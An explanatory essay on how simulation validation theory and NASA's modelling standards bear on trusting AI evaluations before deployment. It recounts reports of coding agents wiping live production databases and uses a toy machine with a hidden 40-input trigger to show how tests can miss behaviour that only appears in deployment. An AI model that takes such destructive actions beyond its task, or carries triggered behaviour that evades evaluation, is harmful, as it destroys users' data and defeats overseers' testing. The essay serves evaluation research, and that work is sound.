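# What simulation validation standards imply for trusting AI behaviour inferred from evaluations

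## What does an AI test have in common with a simulation?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside evaluator runs on an AI model before its release. The AI model is the trained system, such as the one that writes a chatbot's replies. The test takes place in a setting built for the purpose, and the developer uses the results to judge how the model will behave in deployment, when it works for real people on their own files. Engineers make the same kind of judgement when they study a simulated spacecraft before launching a real one. Since the 1970s, researchers in the theory of modelling and simulation have studied what justifies that judgement.

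*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual evaluation as a mix of handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts and prompts from real conversations, which evaluators pick for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Developers want the results to show how the AI model behaves under stress that it will hardly ever meet, and also which kinds of misbehaviour will occur in ordinary use, and how often. Prompts chosen for the first purpose are poorly suited to the second. Suppose an AI model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 prompts that testers wrote to provoke harmful answers. That is worth knowing, but developers can't use it to estimate the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use unless they also know how often ordinary users write such prompts.

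Companies and governments base major release decisions partly on evaluations, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field that more than 100 experts helped guide. The survey also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment results often fail to predict real-world behaviour. Release decisions rely on the inference that if an AI model did something at a certain rate in the test, it will do it at about the same rate in deployment, or at least rarely enough to be acceptable. This follows only if the test resembles deployment in the respects that affect the behaviour. Simulation theorists would want to see that premise defended, but it is easy to leave unstated.

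### A coding agent in a sandbox

Testers can score a chatbot one reply at a time. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, an agent acts, observes the consequences and adapts over many steps, so testers have to give it an environment to act in.

Suppose a company has built a coding agent and gives it 10,000 tasks before release. For each task, the agent gets a written instruction, a few tools (a command line, a file editor, perhaps a small practice database) and a new sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment containing a copy of a software project. An automatic grader checks whether the finished code works and whether the agent destroyed anything it should not have touched. The test arrangement is the agent together with everything the company built around it (instructions, tools, grader, any simulated users).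 The agent destroys nothing in any of the 10,000 tasks, and the company wants to conclude that it will not destroy customers' data.

The most obvious thing missing from the sandbox is a user who can interrupt the agent, change the requirements or withhold a password. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage data from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. Newcomers interrupt the agent in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, against roughly 20% for newcomers, so the amount of supervision depends on the user. The most common reason for interrupting is to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in 5% of interruptions the user has changed the requirements partway through. When the agent stops on its own, 12%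 of the time it is to ask for missing credentials or access.

Testers can add a simulated user, usually a second AI model playing the customer, but then the simulated user needs checking too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the same retail customer-service tasks. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulated user, and the simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than the real participants.

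An AI test may also leave out memory. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of tool-using AI models in several languages, covers only single sessions and lists persistent memory, retrieval, follow-up from users and long workflows as outside its scope. A deployed coding agent may start a task with notes from last week, and those notes may be wrong.

Real work also depends on things outside the conversation, such as a colleague's half-finished change or a payment service that is down. Williams and colleagues point out that a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or alter such outside state, and that rebuilding it exactly can be infeasible. Running the unreleased agent on the live systems instead would risk the harms that the test is meant to predict. So the sandbox will lack some of this outside state however diligent the company is.

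A tester can discard a sandbox when something goes wrong and open another, but some actions in deployment can't be undone. Anthropic had Claude classify tool calls from its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) relays a developer's account of one irreversible action. The developer had connected an agent directly to the live database of a hobby project. The agent ran a command that needs a scratch database, which the command may wipe, but gave it the live database's address. The command deleted all 22 tables. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that an agent doing a minor job in the staging environment (a practice copy of the real service) at the startup PocketOS wiped the production database and its backups. The founder says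 the deletion took a single call, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

Both stories rest on the owners' own reports, and neither shows how common such accidents are. But the mistake in both, confusing something live with something disposable, could not have happened in the company's 10,000 tasks, because everything in them was disposable.

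Finally, deployment is much larger than a test. A later analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people in roughly half a year. Ten thousand tasks is a small number by comparison, and because the tasks come from one company's test-writers, they reflect a narrower range of habits than those people have.

### The parts of a simulation study

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Bernard Zeigler, a systems theorist at the University of Arizona. In *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V*, Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002) distinguish four things that people tend to conflate when they talk about "models". The source system is the real thing under study, treated as a source of data. The simulation model is a set of rules, equations or instructions for generating behaviour like that of the source system. The simulator is the computer or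 program that runs the simulation model. The experimental frame specifies the conditions of the comparison, including the inputs, the circumstances and the outputs the experimenter cares about.

The experimental frame is the least familiar of these and matters most for AI tests. Zeigler and Sarjoughian illustrate it with forest fires. A crew fighting a fire enters the known fuel, wind and terrain, and needs a detailed map of the spread after, say, five hours. A planner protecting a residential area from future fires needs a wider and coarser landscape, a range of possible lightning strikes and weather, and several candidate layouts of fire breaks. The planner's output from each run can be as crude as whether the houses burned. A simulation model that ranks fire breaks well may be useless to the crew, even for the same forest. This is why Zeigler, in *Components of a Theory of Modeling and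 Simulation*, treats validity as a relationship measured for a context, so a simulation model can be called valid only for a particular frame.

Even the moment of measurement is part of the frame. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested smart-home commands in a simulator and then on real lamps monitored by a camera. In five trials of switching a light off, the simulator reported success, but the camera showed the light still on a tenth of a second after each command. The same five trials passed once the lamps had settled. Whether the simulator was right depends on whether the user needs the light off within a tenth of a second. For a user who does, all five trials were false clearances, meaning that the same property passed in the test and then failed in deployment.

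For the coding agent, the source system is the agent working with real users and tools, where its actions have real consequences. The frame must specify which kinds of project count, what permissions the agent has, how long it runs, what counts as destruction, and when someone checks for it. If the grader inspects the files only at the end of each task, it will miss any deletion that the agent has already repaired. Missing those deletions may be acceptable for a hobby project but unacceptable for a hospital.

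### Building it to plan, and building the right thing

Engineers keep two kinds of checking apart. Verification asks whether the simulation does what its specification says. Validation asks how accurately it represents the real world, and NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) adds a condition to that: from the perspective of the intended uses. (Zeigler and Sarjoughian use "verification" more narrowly, for the question whether the simulator executes the simulation model correctly.)

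The company can verify that every task in its sandbox loads, that the tools respond as designed, and that the grader catches planted deletions. The sandbox can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the real world. Zeigler and Sarjoughian warn that even a very detailed simulation model can be badly wrong, simply because some of its detailed parts work differently from their real counterparts. For example, a sandbox might have authentic code and an authentic command line but an unrealistic simulated customer who never loses patience.

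Validation needs something to compare the test results with, which NASA calls the referent. The deployment that the company wants to represent has not happened yet, so it can't supply the data. NASA's definition allows the referent to be the real system, a similar system, or a more faithful simulation, but how closely a substitute matches the real system then becomes a separate issue. The company's best referent data probably come from an earlier agent that customers have already used. Williams and colleagues take a similar approach by having a new AI model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier one.

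### Which part is simulated?

The comparison between AI tests and simulations has so far been a bit imprecise. The forest-fire study simulates everything, including the fire, whereas the company's test puts the real agent in simulated surroundings.

The close engineering equivalent of this is hardware-in-the-loop simulation. ACM SIGSIM's *Hardware-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation* gives the example of operating a space vehicle under simulated inputs to evaluate its autopilot. NASA uses a related term, "stimulation", for feeding artificial signals to real equipment to produce the response under study. The method's appeal is the control it gives engineers. IEEE's *Hardware-in-the-loop simulation* describes how they can make a simulated sensor return an impossible value or imitate a shorted wire, and can log the controller's internal signals alongside the state of the simulated machinery,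 which they cannot do in a vehicle on the road. AI testers have much the same control, since they can make a server fail at a chosen moment or plant a malicious instruction in a file, and they keep a complete record of what the agent did.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) builds the distinction into its notation, with one symbol for the system under test and another for the model of its environment. In one example, a warehouse robot on a test stand has a real gripper and the controller that will ship, but the warehouse is simulated. This test gives good evidence that real code, devices and timing work together. A claim about behaviour in the field needs further evidence that the simulated surroundings cover field conditions and that the results carry over. Contact with people remains a residual risk because the simulated warehouse does not represent it.

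An AI test uses the real AI model, so there is little need to ask whether the model in the test resembles the one in production. The software that feeds text to the model and collects its replies may still differ between test and production, and Williams and colleagues suspect that such a difference was the main reason their test setting failed to match production. Two separate relations remain, and either can be valid or invalid.

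- Relation (a) holds between the test arrangement and deployment. It is valid to the extent that the agent's behaviour in the sandbox matches its behaviour among real users, within the chosen frame.
- Relation (b) holds between a researcher's explanation of the AI model and the AI model itself. An explanation such as "the agent checks whether a database is live before wiping it" is a simulation model in the full sense, a small set of rules that stands in for something much larger. It is valid to the extent that the AI model really behaves, and perhaps really works, that way.

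Evidence for one of these relations is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Two explanations could account for the company's clean result. The agent may check whether data are live before deleting them, or it may wipe any database that a tool requests as scratch space, without checking anything. Both explanations fit all 10,000 tasks, because every database in the sandbox is scratch and the grader would pass either behaviour. They predict different behaviour once a customer connects the agent to a live database. A better sandbox, containing something the agent must not wipe, would strengthen relation (a) and also help to decide between the explanations. A closer study of the AI model might decide between them with no change to the sandbox. The company would then know something about relation (b), but its 10,000 passes would remain as weak a guide to deployment as before.

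The reverse can also happen. A sandbox might match deployment closely enough for its failure rates to carry over, even though the researchers' explanation of why the agent fails is wrong. The company could accept that while the users and tools stayed the same, but it would have little basis for predicting failures once they changed.

Zeigler's simulation theory has three grades of validity. Roughly, a model has replicative validity if it agrees with behaviour already observed, predictive validity if it agrees with behaviour not yet observed, and structural validity if it agrees with the inner workings that produce the behaviour. Two of these terms have different meanings in psychological testing. There, "predictive validity" is a correlation between test scores and a later outcome, such as job performance, and "structural validity" concerns whether the pattern of answers to a questionnaire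 fits the trait its designers had in mind. Writers on AI benchmarks may use either vocabulary. A benchmark whose scores correlate with later success has predictive validity in the psychologists' sense, but may still fall well short of it in Zeigler's.

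## What do replicative, predictive and structural validity each require?

Zeigler's definitions of the three grades of validity changed between the 1970s and 2002, and the change affects how much a finite set of test results can establish. Klaus Troitzsch's *Validating Simulation Models* (2004) quotes the earlier version from the textbook in which Zeigler first set out the theory in 1976. In that version, a simulation model has replicative validity if it matches data that researchers have already acquired from the real system, and predictive validity if it matches data before researchers acquire them. It has structural validity if it also reflects "the way in which the real system operates" to produce its behaviour.

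In the later version, Zeigler and Sarjoughian tie each grade of validity to a level of description at which the simulation model and the source system must agree. The eight levels range from a bare list of the system's inputs and outputs to a full network of its parts.

| Level | What a description at this level contains | Grade that needs agreement here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The time scale, the possible inputs and the possible outputs | None |
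| 1: input-output relation | Which outputs can accompany which inputs | Replicative |
| 2: input-output function | Which output follows each input from each starting state | Predictive |
| 3: input-output system | The internal states, and the rules for changing state and producing output | Structural |
| 4 and 5 | The same rules in finer form, first for elementary inputs and then with states split into separate variables | Structural |
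| 6 and 7 | The component systems and how they influence one another | Structural |

A lamp with a single push button illustrates the difference between levels 1 and 2. Each press turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. Suppose a researcher can press the button once per trial and look at the lamp afterwards, without knowing whether it was on or off before. The records will show the lamp on after some presses and off after others. A simulation model that tosses a coin after each press can produce exactly these two outcomes, so it agrees with the lamp at level 1. It fails at level 2 because pressing the button when the lamp is off always turns it on, while the coin gives that result only half the time. A simulation model that switches back and forth as the lamp does will pass at level 2, but only if the researcher starts it in the same state as the lamp.

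Validity here also depends on the frame. If the researcher may press twice per trial, the coin model fails even at level 1, because it will sometimes give light after both presses and the lamp never does.

### Where the two versions part

Under the 1976 wording, researchers can settle replicative validity by checking the model against their existing records. Zeigler and Sarjoughian instead require the model and the system to agree, within an acceptable tolerance, in "all the experiments possible within the experimental frame", including those nobody has run. A finite set of tests can refute such agreement but usually can't establish it.

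The exception is a frame small enough to test exhaustively. A device with two buttons has 2,097,150 different sequences of one to twenty presses, and a computer could run them all. Text has far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, even a short prompt of ten words has about 10^47 possible versions, though most are gibberish.

The 2002 version of replicative validity already covers experiments that nobody has run, but from agreement at this level (level 1) a researcher can infer only which outputs could occur. Predictive validity (level 2) also takes the system's starting state into account, so the researcher can infer which output will occur.

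The later wording also correctly classifies data that already exist but that the modeller hasn't seen. Suppose a colleague collected some data before the modeller began work and kept them hidden. Going by date, matching these data would count only as replication, even though it is as hard as matching next year's. Zeigler and Sarjoughian refer instead to behaviour "as yet unseen", so matching the colleague's data counts as prediction.

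Real tests are finite, so the most practical reading borrows from both versions. On this reading, replicative validity requires the simulation to match the input-output behaviour observed within a frame. Predictive validity also requires correct output for cases not yet observed, when the simulation starts from the matching state. Structural validity further requires the simulation to match the internal steps and components that produce the behaviour. A claim of agreement across every possible experiment in the frame goes beyond the records and needs further argument.

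### Comparing the insides of two systems

Two systems can work in the same way without having the same number of internal states, so structural validity needs a method of comparison that tolerates differences in detail. That method is to find a homomorphism, a correspondence between the states of two systems that holds through every change of state and every output. Zeigler and Sarjoughian use it to show that a simulator runs a simulation model correctly. Whenever the model goes through states a, b, c and d, the simulator must go through corresponding states A, B, C and D, though it may take many small computing steps between them. A homomorphism can also be used to compare a simulation model with the real system. According to the textbook *Theory of Modeling and Simulation*, any claim that relates systems, models and simulators must ultimately take the form of an equivalence or a mapping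 of this kind.

A simulation model of a traffic light might have three states, green, amber and red, and one input, "advance", which moves it from green to amber, amber to red, and red to green. The real controller might have six states, because it has a main lamp and a spare for each colour and alternates between main and spare at every change to spread the wear. From green on the main lamp it goes to amber on the spare, then red on the main, then green on the spare, and so on. An engineer can check for a homomorphism in three steps.

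1. Pair every state of the controller with a state of the simulation model. Here the engineer ignores which lamp is lit, so "green, main" and "green, spare" both pair with "green".
2. Check the outputs. In each of the six pairs, drivers must see the same colour.
3. Check the changes of state. From "green, main", advancing the controller leads to "amber, spare", whose partner is "amber". Going to the partner first gives "green", and advancing the simulation model from there also leads to "amber". The two routes must end in the same place for all six states.

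Let h(s) be the partner of the controller's state s, let N(s, x) be the controller's next state after input x, and let n be the corresponding rule in the simulation model. The third step requires that h(N(s, x)) = n(h(s), x) for every state s and every input x.

If the two systems start in partner states, they will be in partner states after one input, and so after any number of inputs. The six checks therefore cover input sequences of every length, which no amount of watching the light could do.

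But the engineer must be able to see the six states. Suppose a wiring fault makes the controller jump from "green, spare" straight to red. The third step fails at that state, so the engineer finds the fault at once. A passer-by who starts watching at "green, main" sees three correct changes, from green to amber, amber to red and red to green, before the fault shows at the fourth.

A homomorphic model can omit details of the system it represents. The three-state model leaves out the lamps, which is fine for studying traffic, but a technician who wants to know when the spare green lamp will wear out needs all six states. Structural validity, like the other grades, depends on what the user wants to know.

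### How close, and over what range

So far the light has been either right or wrong, but most simulations produce quantities, so the user must decide how much error to accept. In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023) make validity depend on three choices: the experimental frame, a way to measure the distance between real and simulated results, and the maximum distance allowed.

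They demonstrate this on a resistor, a component that limits electric current. Their simpler formula treats its resistance as constant, and a second formula lets resistance change with temperature. They measured the real resistor at five temperatures and counted a formula as valid at any temperature where its result was within 0.1 ohm of the measurement (a limit they call naive and chose only for the demonstration). The temperature-dependent formula was valid at all five temperatures, while the constant one failed only at 180°C. At lower temperatures, the constant formula is still the better choice because it is accurate enough and takes less computation.

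A simulation model can therefore be valid to a tighter or looser tolerance, and over a wider or narrower frame. Zeigler and Sarjoughian note that it is easier to find a valid model for a more restrictive frame, because such a frame permits less experimentation. A developer whose model fails validation can always narrow the frame until the model passes, and this is acceptable provided the claims made for the model are narrowed too.

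In *A Theory of Structural Model Validity in Simulation*, Martens and Put (1999) prefer degrees of validity to a pass-or-fail verdict for a statistical reason. Every simulation model contains some error, so a statistical test for the absence of error will reject any model given enough samples, however trivial the error is. The verdict then depends on how much data the researchers collected. Measuring the distance between the model and the real system avoids this problem.

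Mittal and colleagues also separate the conditions they tested from the range they infer. They tested a handful of temperatures and infer that the constant formula is valid from 31°C to 144°C, and the other from 31°C to 180°C. These ranges are each formula's domain of validation, if one accepts that the formulas also hold between the tested temperatures. That is reasonable for a resistor, because physics gives no reason to expect its resistance to jump at 97°C and return to normal at 98°C. The inference therefore depends on knowledge of how resistors behave as well as on the measurements.

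### Two machines that pass the same tests

Some systems do change their behaviour abruptly. For example, two machines might each receive a string of 0s and 1s, and either comply or refuse after each input. Machine A has a single state and always complies. Machine B complies until it has received one particular sequence of 40 consecutive inputs. It refuses after the 40th input and after every later one until someone restarts it.

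B's internal state tracks how much of the sequence its latest inputs match. This takes 41 states, one for each number of matching inputs from zero to 39 and one for after the sequence is complete. Each state has two possible inputs, so B has 82 transitions.

Suppose testers run every sequence of up to 20 inputs on B, restarting it each time. B complies in all 2,097,150 runs, and a researcher proposes machine A as a simulation model of B, which amounts to claiming that B always complies. How good a model of B is A?

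A matches all the recorded data, so it has replicative validity in the 1976 sense. If the frame consists of runs of at most 20 inputs from a restart, A also has replicative validity in the stricter 2002 sense, because the testers have tested every run in the frame. It has predictive validity too, since it will correctly predict any further run of that length. If the frame allows runs of 40 inputs, A still matches the recorded data but has neither replicative validity in the 2002 sense nor predictive validity.

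A different starting state can make A wrong, just as a longer run can. Suppose the testers restarted B between sessions, but users leave it running. B may then begin a session having already matched 39 inputs, and it can refuse on the first input of that session. A would be wrong even if every session were shorter than the ones the testers ran.

To establish structural validity, the researcher has to pair all of B's states with A's only state and check all 82 transitions. A complies on every transition, but B refuses on three: the one that completes the sequence and the two that lead from the forty-first state back to itself. So the pairing is not a homomorphism. Runs of at most 20 inputs from a restart can exercise only 40 of the 82 transitions, and the pairing works on those 40. A researcher who looked only at the parts of B that were active during the tests would therefore also find nothing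 wrong with A.

The choice of distance measure matters for a machine like B. If someone feeds it 40 random inputs after a restart, the chance of a refusal is one in 2^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. A is therefore an almost perfect model of B by average error over such runs, but as bad as possible by worst error. The right measure depends on the consequences of a refusal and on whether the inputs are random or come from someone who knows the sequence.

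### Moore's theorem

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that the testers' problem is general. He studied finite state machines, which have a finite number of internal states and fixed rules that determine their next state and their output. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results, but that some further experiment would distinguish from the first. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) recounts that Moore was interested in reverse engineering and concluded that no experiments on a completely unknown machine could single it out from all possible machines.

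The proof is that an experiment reveals a finite list of transitions, which may be the complete set of rules for a small machine or part of the rules for a bigger one with extra states that the experiment never reached. We can add such states in any number of ways, as in the step from machine A to machine B. Fields concludes that observation can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) adds that the very next output of a black box can come as a complete surprise.

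Moore's theorem allows for surprises but does not make them likely, because it concerns only which machines the test results logically rule out, not how probable the remaining ones are. Fields stresses that scientists can still build theories from what they observe and test them further, and that the theorem undermines only the assumption that such a theory is complete. A tester who has other grounds for thinking that a machine is simple can combine them with the test results, but can't infer that simplicity from the results alone.

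Engineers who test communication software face the same obstacle. They have a specification, which is a machine they understand, and an implementation, which they treat as a black box. Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing* that for any test sequence, one can easily construct a faulty implementation that gives all the right outputs, because even a very long test may never reach the faulty part. They therefore assume that the implementation has no more states than the specification. Under that assumption and a few milder ones, complete test suites exist, and passing one proves that the implementation conforms to the specification.

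The assumption would exclude machine B, which has 41 states while A has one. Testers who allow for 41 states in effect face a combination lock, an example that Yannakakis credits to Moore in a talk on testing. A tester may have to try d^(n−1) combinations to identify a lock with n states and d possible inputs, which is again 2^40 for a lock of B's size.

An AI model is also a finite state machine if its operators switch off the randomness in its choice of words and it can take in only a limited amount of text. The number of states is therefore bounded, but the bound is too large to be useful. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) and room for only 1,000 of them could be given about 10^4,699 different texts.

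### The right output for the wrong reason

Even if researchers somehow observed everything a system does within a frame, they might still be wrong about how it works. Lee and Yannakakis call two machines equivalent if no input sequence can distinguish them, and isomorphic if they are identical apart from the names of their states. Isomorphic machines are always equivalent, but equivalent machines need not be isomorphic. For example, a machine with two states that complies in both is equivalent to machine A but has a different structure. More testing would eventually have exposed B, but it can never distinguish A from this two-state machine.

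That case is harmless because the spare state changes nothing. Martens and Put give a less harmless example. Items arrive at a machine every half minute, and the machine normally handles one a minute, so a queue builds up. When the queue exceeds five items, the machine works at four times its normal speed until the queue is empty. An analyst sees the machine speed up at perfectly regular intervals and concludes that a timer triggers it. The analyst's model reproduces every observation, but the analyst is wrong about the cause, which is the length of the queue.

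As long as items keep arriving every half minute, the mistake makes no difference. If they start arriving every two minutes, no queue forms and the real machine never speeds up, but the analyst's simulated machine still speeds up on its timer. Random arrivals would probably expose the mistake too, although Martens and Put believe it could still go undetected. A record of speed alongside queue length would show the real machine speeding up whenever the queue passed five, and a timer running independently of the queue would not reproduce that pattern.

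Troitzsch describes a real simulation with this fault. It concerned about 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate between 1950 and 1990. In the early years most had a staff that was either largely male or largely female, and hardly any had between 40% and 60% women. By the early 1970s nearly all the staffs were mixed. The simulation rested on three assumptions:

- men and women were equally likely, overall, to replace teachers who left;
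- men stayed in their jobs about twice as long as women;
- a newly appointed woman was more likely to go to a school that already had more women, with a coefficient, κ, setting how strong this pull was.

The simulation reproduced the change well when it started from a distribution close to that of 1950, with κ set to 0.5. The two sets of curves were similar but not identical.

Yet the real staffs became mixed because the pupils did, not for the reasons in the simulation. The proportion of girls in grammar schools rose steeply in the 1950s and 1960s, and most small towns could not afford separate schools for boys and girls. As Troitzsch points out, officials in the education ministry did not draw random numbers to decide who taught where. The simulation's three assumptions include neither the pupils nor the towns' budgets.

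The simulation has replicative validity, at least for the broad pattern. Its predictive validity is harder to judge. Troitzsch notes that someone could in principle have stated the assumptions in 1950, which would have made the simulation a successful forecast. This would have been impressive only if that person had also chosen 0.5 for κ in 1950, without knowing the outcome. The simulation plainly lacks structural validity. Troitzsch compares it with the work of Mesopotamian priests, who usually predicted eclipses correctly from a theory of planetary motion that later astronomers discarded.

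The missing structure would have mattered to anyone using the simulation for policy. An official in 1955 might have asked what would happen if the state paid small towns to keep boys and girls apart. The simulation has no input for the subsidy, so it would show the staffs mixing on schedule, whereas history suggests that many would have stayed as they were. Any explanation of the company's coding agent could mislead in the same way, even if it fits all of the agent's sandbox results.

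### Do the grades form a ladder?

In theory, structural validity implies predictive validity, which in turn implies replicative validity. Zeigler and Sarjoughian define predictive validity to include replicative validity, and a simulation model that goes through the same internal steps as its source system will also produce the same outputs. Martens and Put argue that all of a real system's behaviour comes from its structure, so a model that gets the structure right will also get the behaviour right.

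Early modellers in the social sciences, Troitzsch reports, aimed at structural validity first and paid little attention to replicative and predictive validity. They had little choice, since they lacked data to compare with their models' results. Collecting social data is expensive, and long series on one person or group are often impossible to get. Asking people about their attitudes may change those attitudes, and a group may gain and lose members before anyone has observed it long enough to estimate much. Structural validity is the most demanding of the three, and Troitzsch adds that it is harder to achieve for societies than for inanimate things, because people interact in far more ways.

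In one of Troitzsch's examples, a simulation of a lake polluted by fertiliser includes farmers who weigh a tax on fertiliser against a bigger crop, and local authorities who decide whether to dredge or to harvest the algae. Real farmers and officials can judge whether they follow the rules behind these simulated decisions. If they say they do, that is some evidence of structural validity, and it doesn't require decades of records. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because people can be mistaken about why they do things.

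Even in theory, the ladder holds only for exact agreement within a single frame. If agreement is only approximate, a simulation model can be nearly right in structure but badly wrong in behaviour. In the school simulation, the staffs mix with κ at 0.5, but Troitzsch notes that with κ above 1 they would have remained segregated and become more so. If a real school system worked by the three assumptions, with a true κ slightly below 1, a researcher who had every part of the mechanism right but set κ slightly above 1 would predict the opposite of what happened.

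## How do engineering standards decide how much validation is enough?

Zeigler's grades describe the kind of agreement between a simulation and a real system, but not how much agreement a particular decision needs, such as whether to approve a launch. Engineering standards seldom use Zeigler's names. They grade the harm that a wrong simulation could do and the strength of the evidence supporting the simulation.

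NASA wrote the first version of its standard partly in response to findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The 2024 version has 43 requirements, and most oblige engineers to record something, such as the simulation's assumptions or its known defects. None specifies how good a simulation must be. Each programme sets its own thresholds, and its engineers must report any shortfall. In its handbook on applying the standard, NASA (2026) advises programmes to set their criteria before validation starts, because otherwise the results may sway their view of what is acceptable.

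### How much depends on the simulation

NASA rates each use of a simulation on two five-level scales, influence and consequence. Influence is lowest when engineers already have ample data from the real system in operation, and highest ("controlling") when the simulation is their only information. Consequence measures the damage a wrong decision could cause. For people it ranges from no harm to permanent disability or death, and for equipment the top level is destruction or irrecoverable loss of function. The two ratings place the simulation in a matrix, which programmes may adjust.

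| Influence on the decision | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

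A simulation in a red cell is a clear candidate for full compliance with the standard. For one in a yellow cell, the programme's managers and the agency's technical authority decide together whether it should comply. For one in a green cell, there is no critical reason to comply.

If the 10,000 sandbox tasks are the company's only evidence, their influence on the release decision is controlling. NASA wrote the consequence scale for flight and ground systems, so it has to be adapted to AI agents. An agent that wipes a customer's only copy of a database causes an irrecoverable loss, which is catastrophic. If the customer can restore the data from a backup, the service is offline for a while, which is moderate. Both cases are red, and the decision turns yellow only if the worst the agent can do is cause a brief disturbance.

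The company can move down the matrix by collecting other evidence. Ample records from an earlier agent doing similar work would lower the sandbox's influence to 4, turning the case with a backup yellow. The case without a backup would stay red until the company had some data on the new agent among real customers, and even ample data would leave it yellow. With this other evidence, the release would depend less on the sandbox, so errors in the sandbox would matter less, but the agent itself would be no safer.

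The company can also reduce the consequence, for instance by backing up every database before the agent accesses it. But the maker of a general-purpose agent can't choose its column freely, because the same agent may work on a hobby project and on a hospital's records. Unless the company controls who uses the agent and for what, the hospital use determines the column.

The matrix also lets engineers do less for some simulations than for others. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulation architectures, notes that engineers must review the requirements again whenever they modify a simulation, and describes the standard as particularly suited to highly critical simulations. An AI developer that updates its agent and its tests every few weeks would find these reviews more of a burden than spacecraft builders do.

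### Grading the evidence

Engineers then grade the simulation from level 0 to 4 on each of eleven factors, including the quality of its data, the independence of its reviewers and how well it passed verification. A simulation reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA advises against combining the factors into one score, so excellent verification can't make up for poor validation. Three factors matter most for an AI test.

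| Level | Validation | Uncertainty | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The intended use is clear, and the simulation's design suits the problem | Engineers have identified sources of uncertainty in the inputs and described them in words | Engineers estimate sensitivity by analogy with similar problems |
| 2 | Some important outputs match measurements from a representative system | Engineers have put numbers on most sources, and traced their effect on the outputs by simplified methods | Engineers have measured sensitivity to a few variables |
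| 3 | All important outputs match measurements on the real system in a representative environment, over a significant part of its operating range | Most outputs have numerical estimates that take in every known source | Engineers have measured sensitivity to many variables, and to some combinations |
| 4 | All outputs match measurements on the real system in its operating environment, over its whole range | Every output has a statistical analysis, based on rigorous and validated methods, that takes in every known source | Engineers have measured sensitivity to most variables, including most or all of the critical ones, and to many combinations |

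From level 2 upwards, a more faithful simulation can take the place of the measurements, provided that it has reached the same level itself.

NASA's handbook gives level 4, its top level for validation, to a simulation of the International Space Station's solar arrays. The simulation predicted the electric current from the arrays when other parts of the station cast shadows on them. Engineers found that its results agreed well with video stills and electrical readings from orbit. It received the top level even though it used simplified shapes for the station and left out most of the light reflected from nearby hardware.

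Those engineers had a station already in orbit, but according to the handbook, a mission with a single spacecraft can reach at most validation level 3 before its first flight, because level 4 needs results from the actual system in operation. The same limit applies to the coding agent before its release. Without outside data for comparison, the sandbox can reach level 1 at best. If its results for an earlier agent match that agent's record among customers, it might reach level 2. For level 3, the company could have its own staff use the new agent on real projects and check the results against the sandbox's predictions. Level 4 would require results from customers' use of the agent after release.

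However, an AI developer can release an agent to a few hundred customers and compare their results with the sandbox before a wider release. NASA usually can't run a trial like this, so the developer's position is closer to an aircraft maker's. The handbook contrasts NASA's one-of-a-kind systems with commercial aviation, where hours of flight testing in the operational environment can reduce the risk. The first customers to use an agent do bear a real risk, so a limited release needs its own justification.

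A "match" in the table is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because NASA's minimum is only some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurements. Suppose the sandbox results imply that the agent will destroy data in between zero and one in 1,000 tasks, while an earlier agent's records imply a rate between one in 5,000 and one in 2,000. The ranges overlap, but mostly because the sandbox's range is so wide. Handbook guidance recommends statistical tests over a visual check, and a programme can also set its own stricter criterion.

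NASA's scheme distinguishes chance variation (aleatory uncertainty), such as the agent choosing different words on each run, from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), such as the company not knowing how many customers will connect a live database. NASA's handbook warns against being too quick to treat uncertainty as chance, which makes the calculations easier but can produce very misleading results. A confidence interval calculated from the 10,000 tasks has this weakness because it accounts only for chance variation among tasks of the kind the company wrote.

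Even level 4 covers only known sources of uncertainty. Someone who had tested machine B from the previous section only with short sequences would not have listed its 40-input trigger. A simulation could therefore reach the top level for uncertainty while its users did not know about the behaviour that mattered most. NASA recommends that engineers record significant effects they left out of the analysis, but they can record only effects they have thought of.

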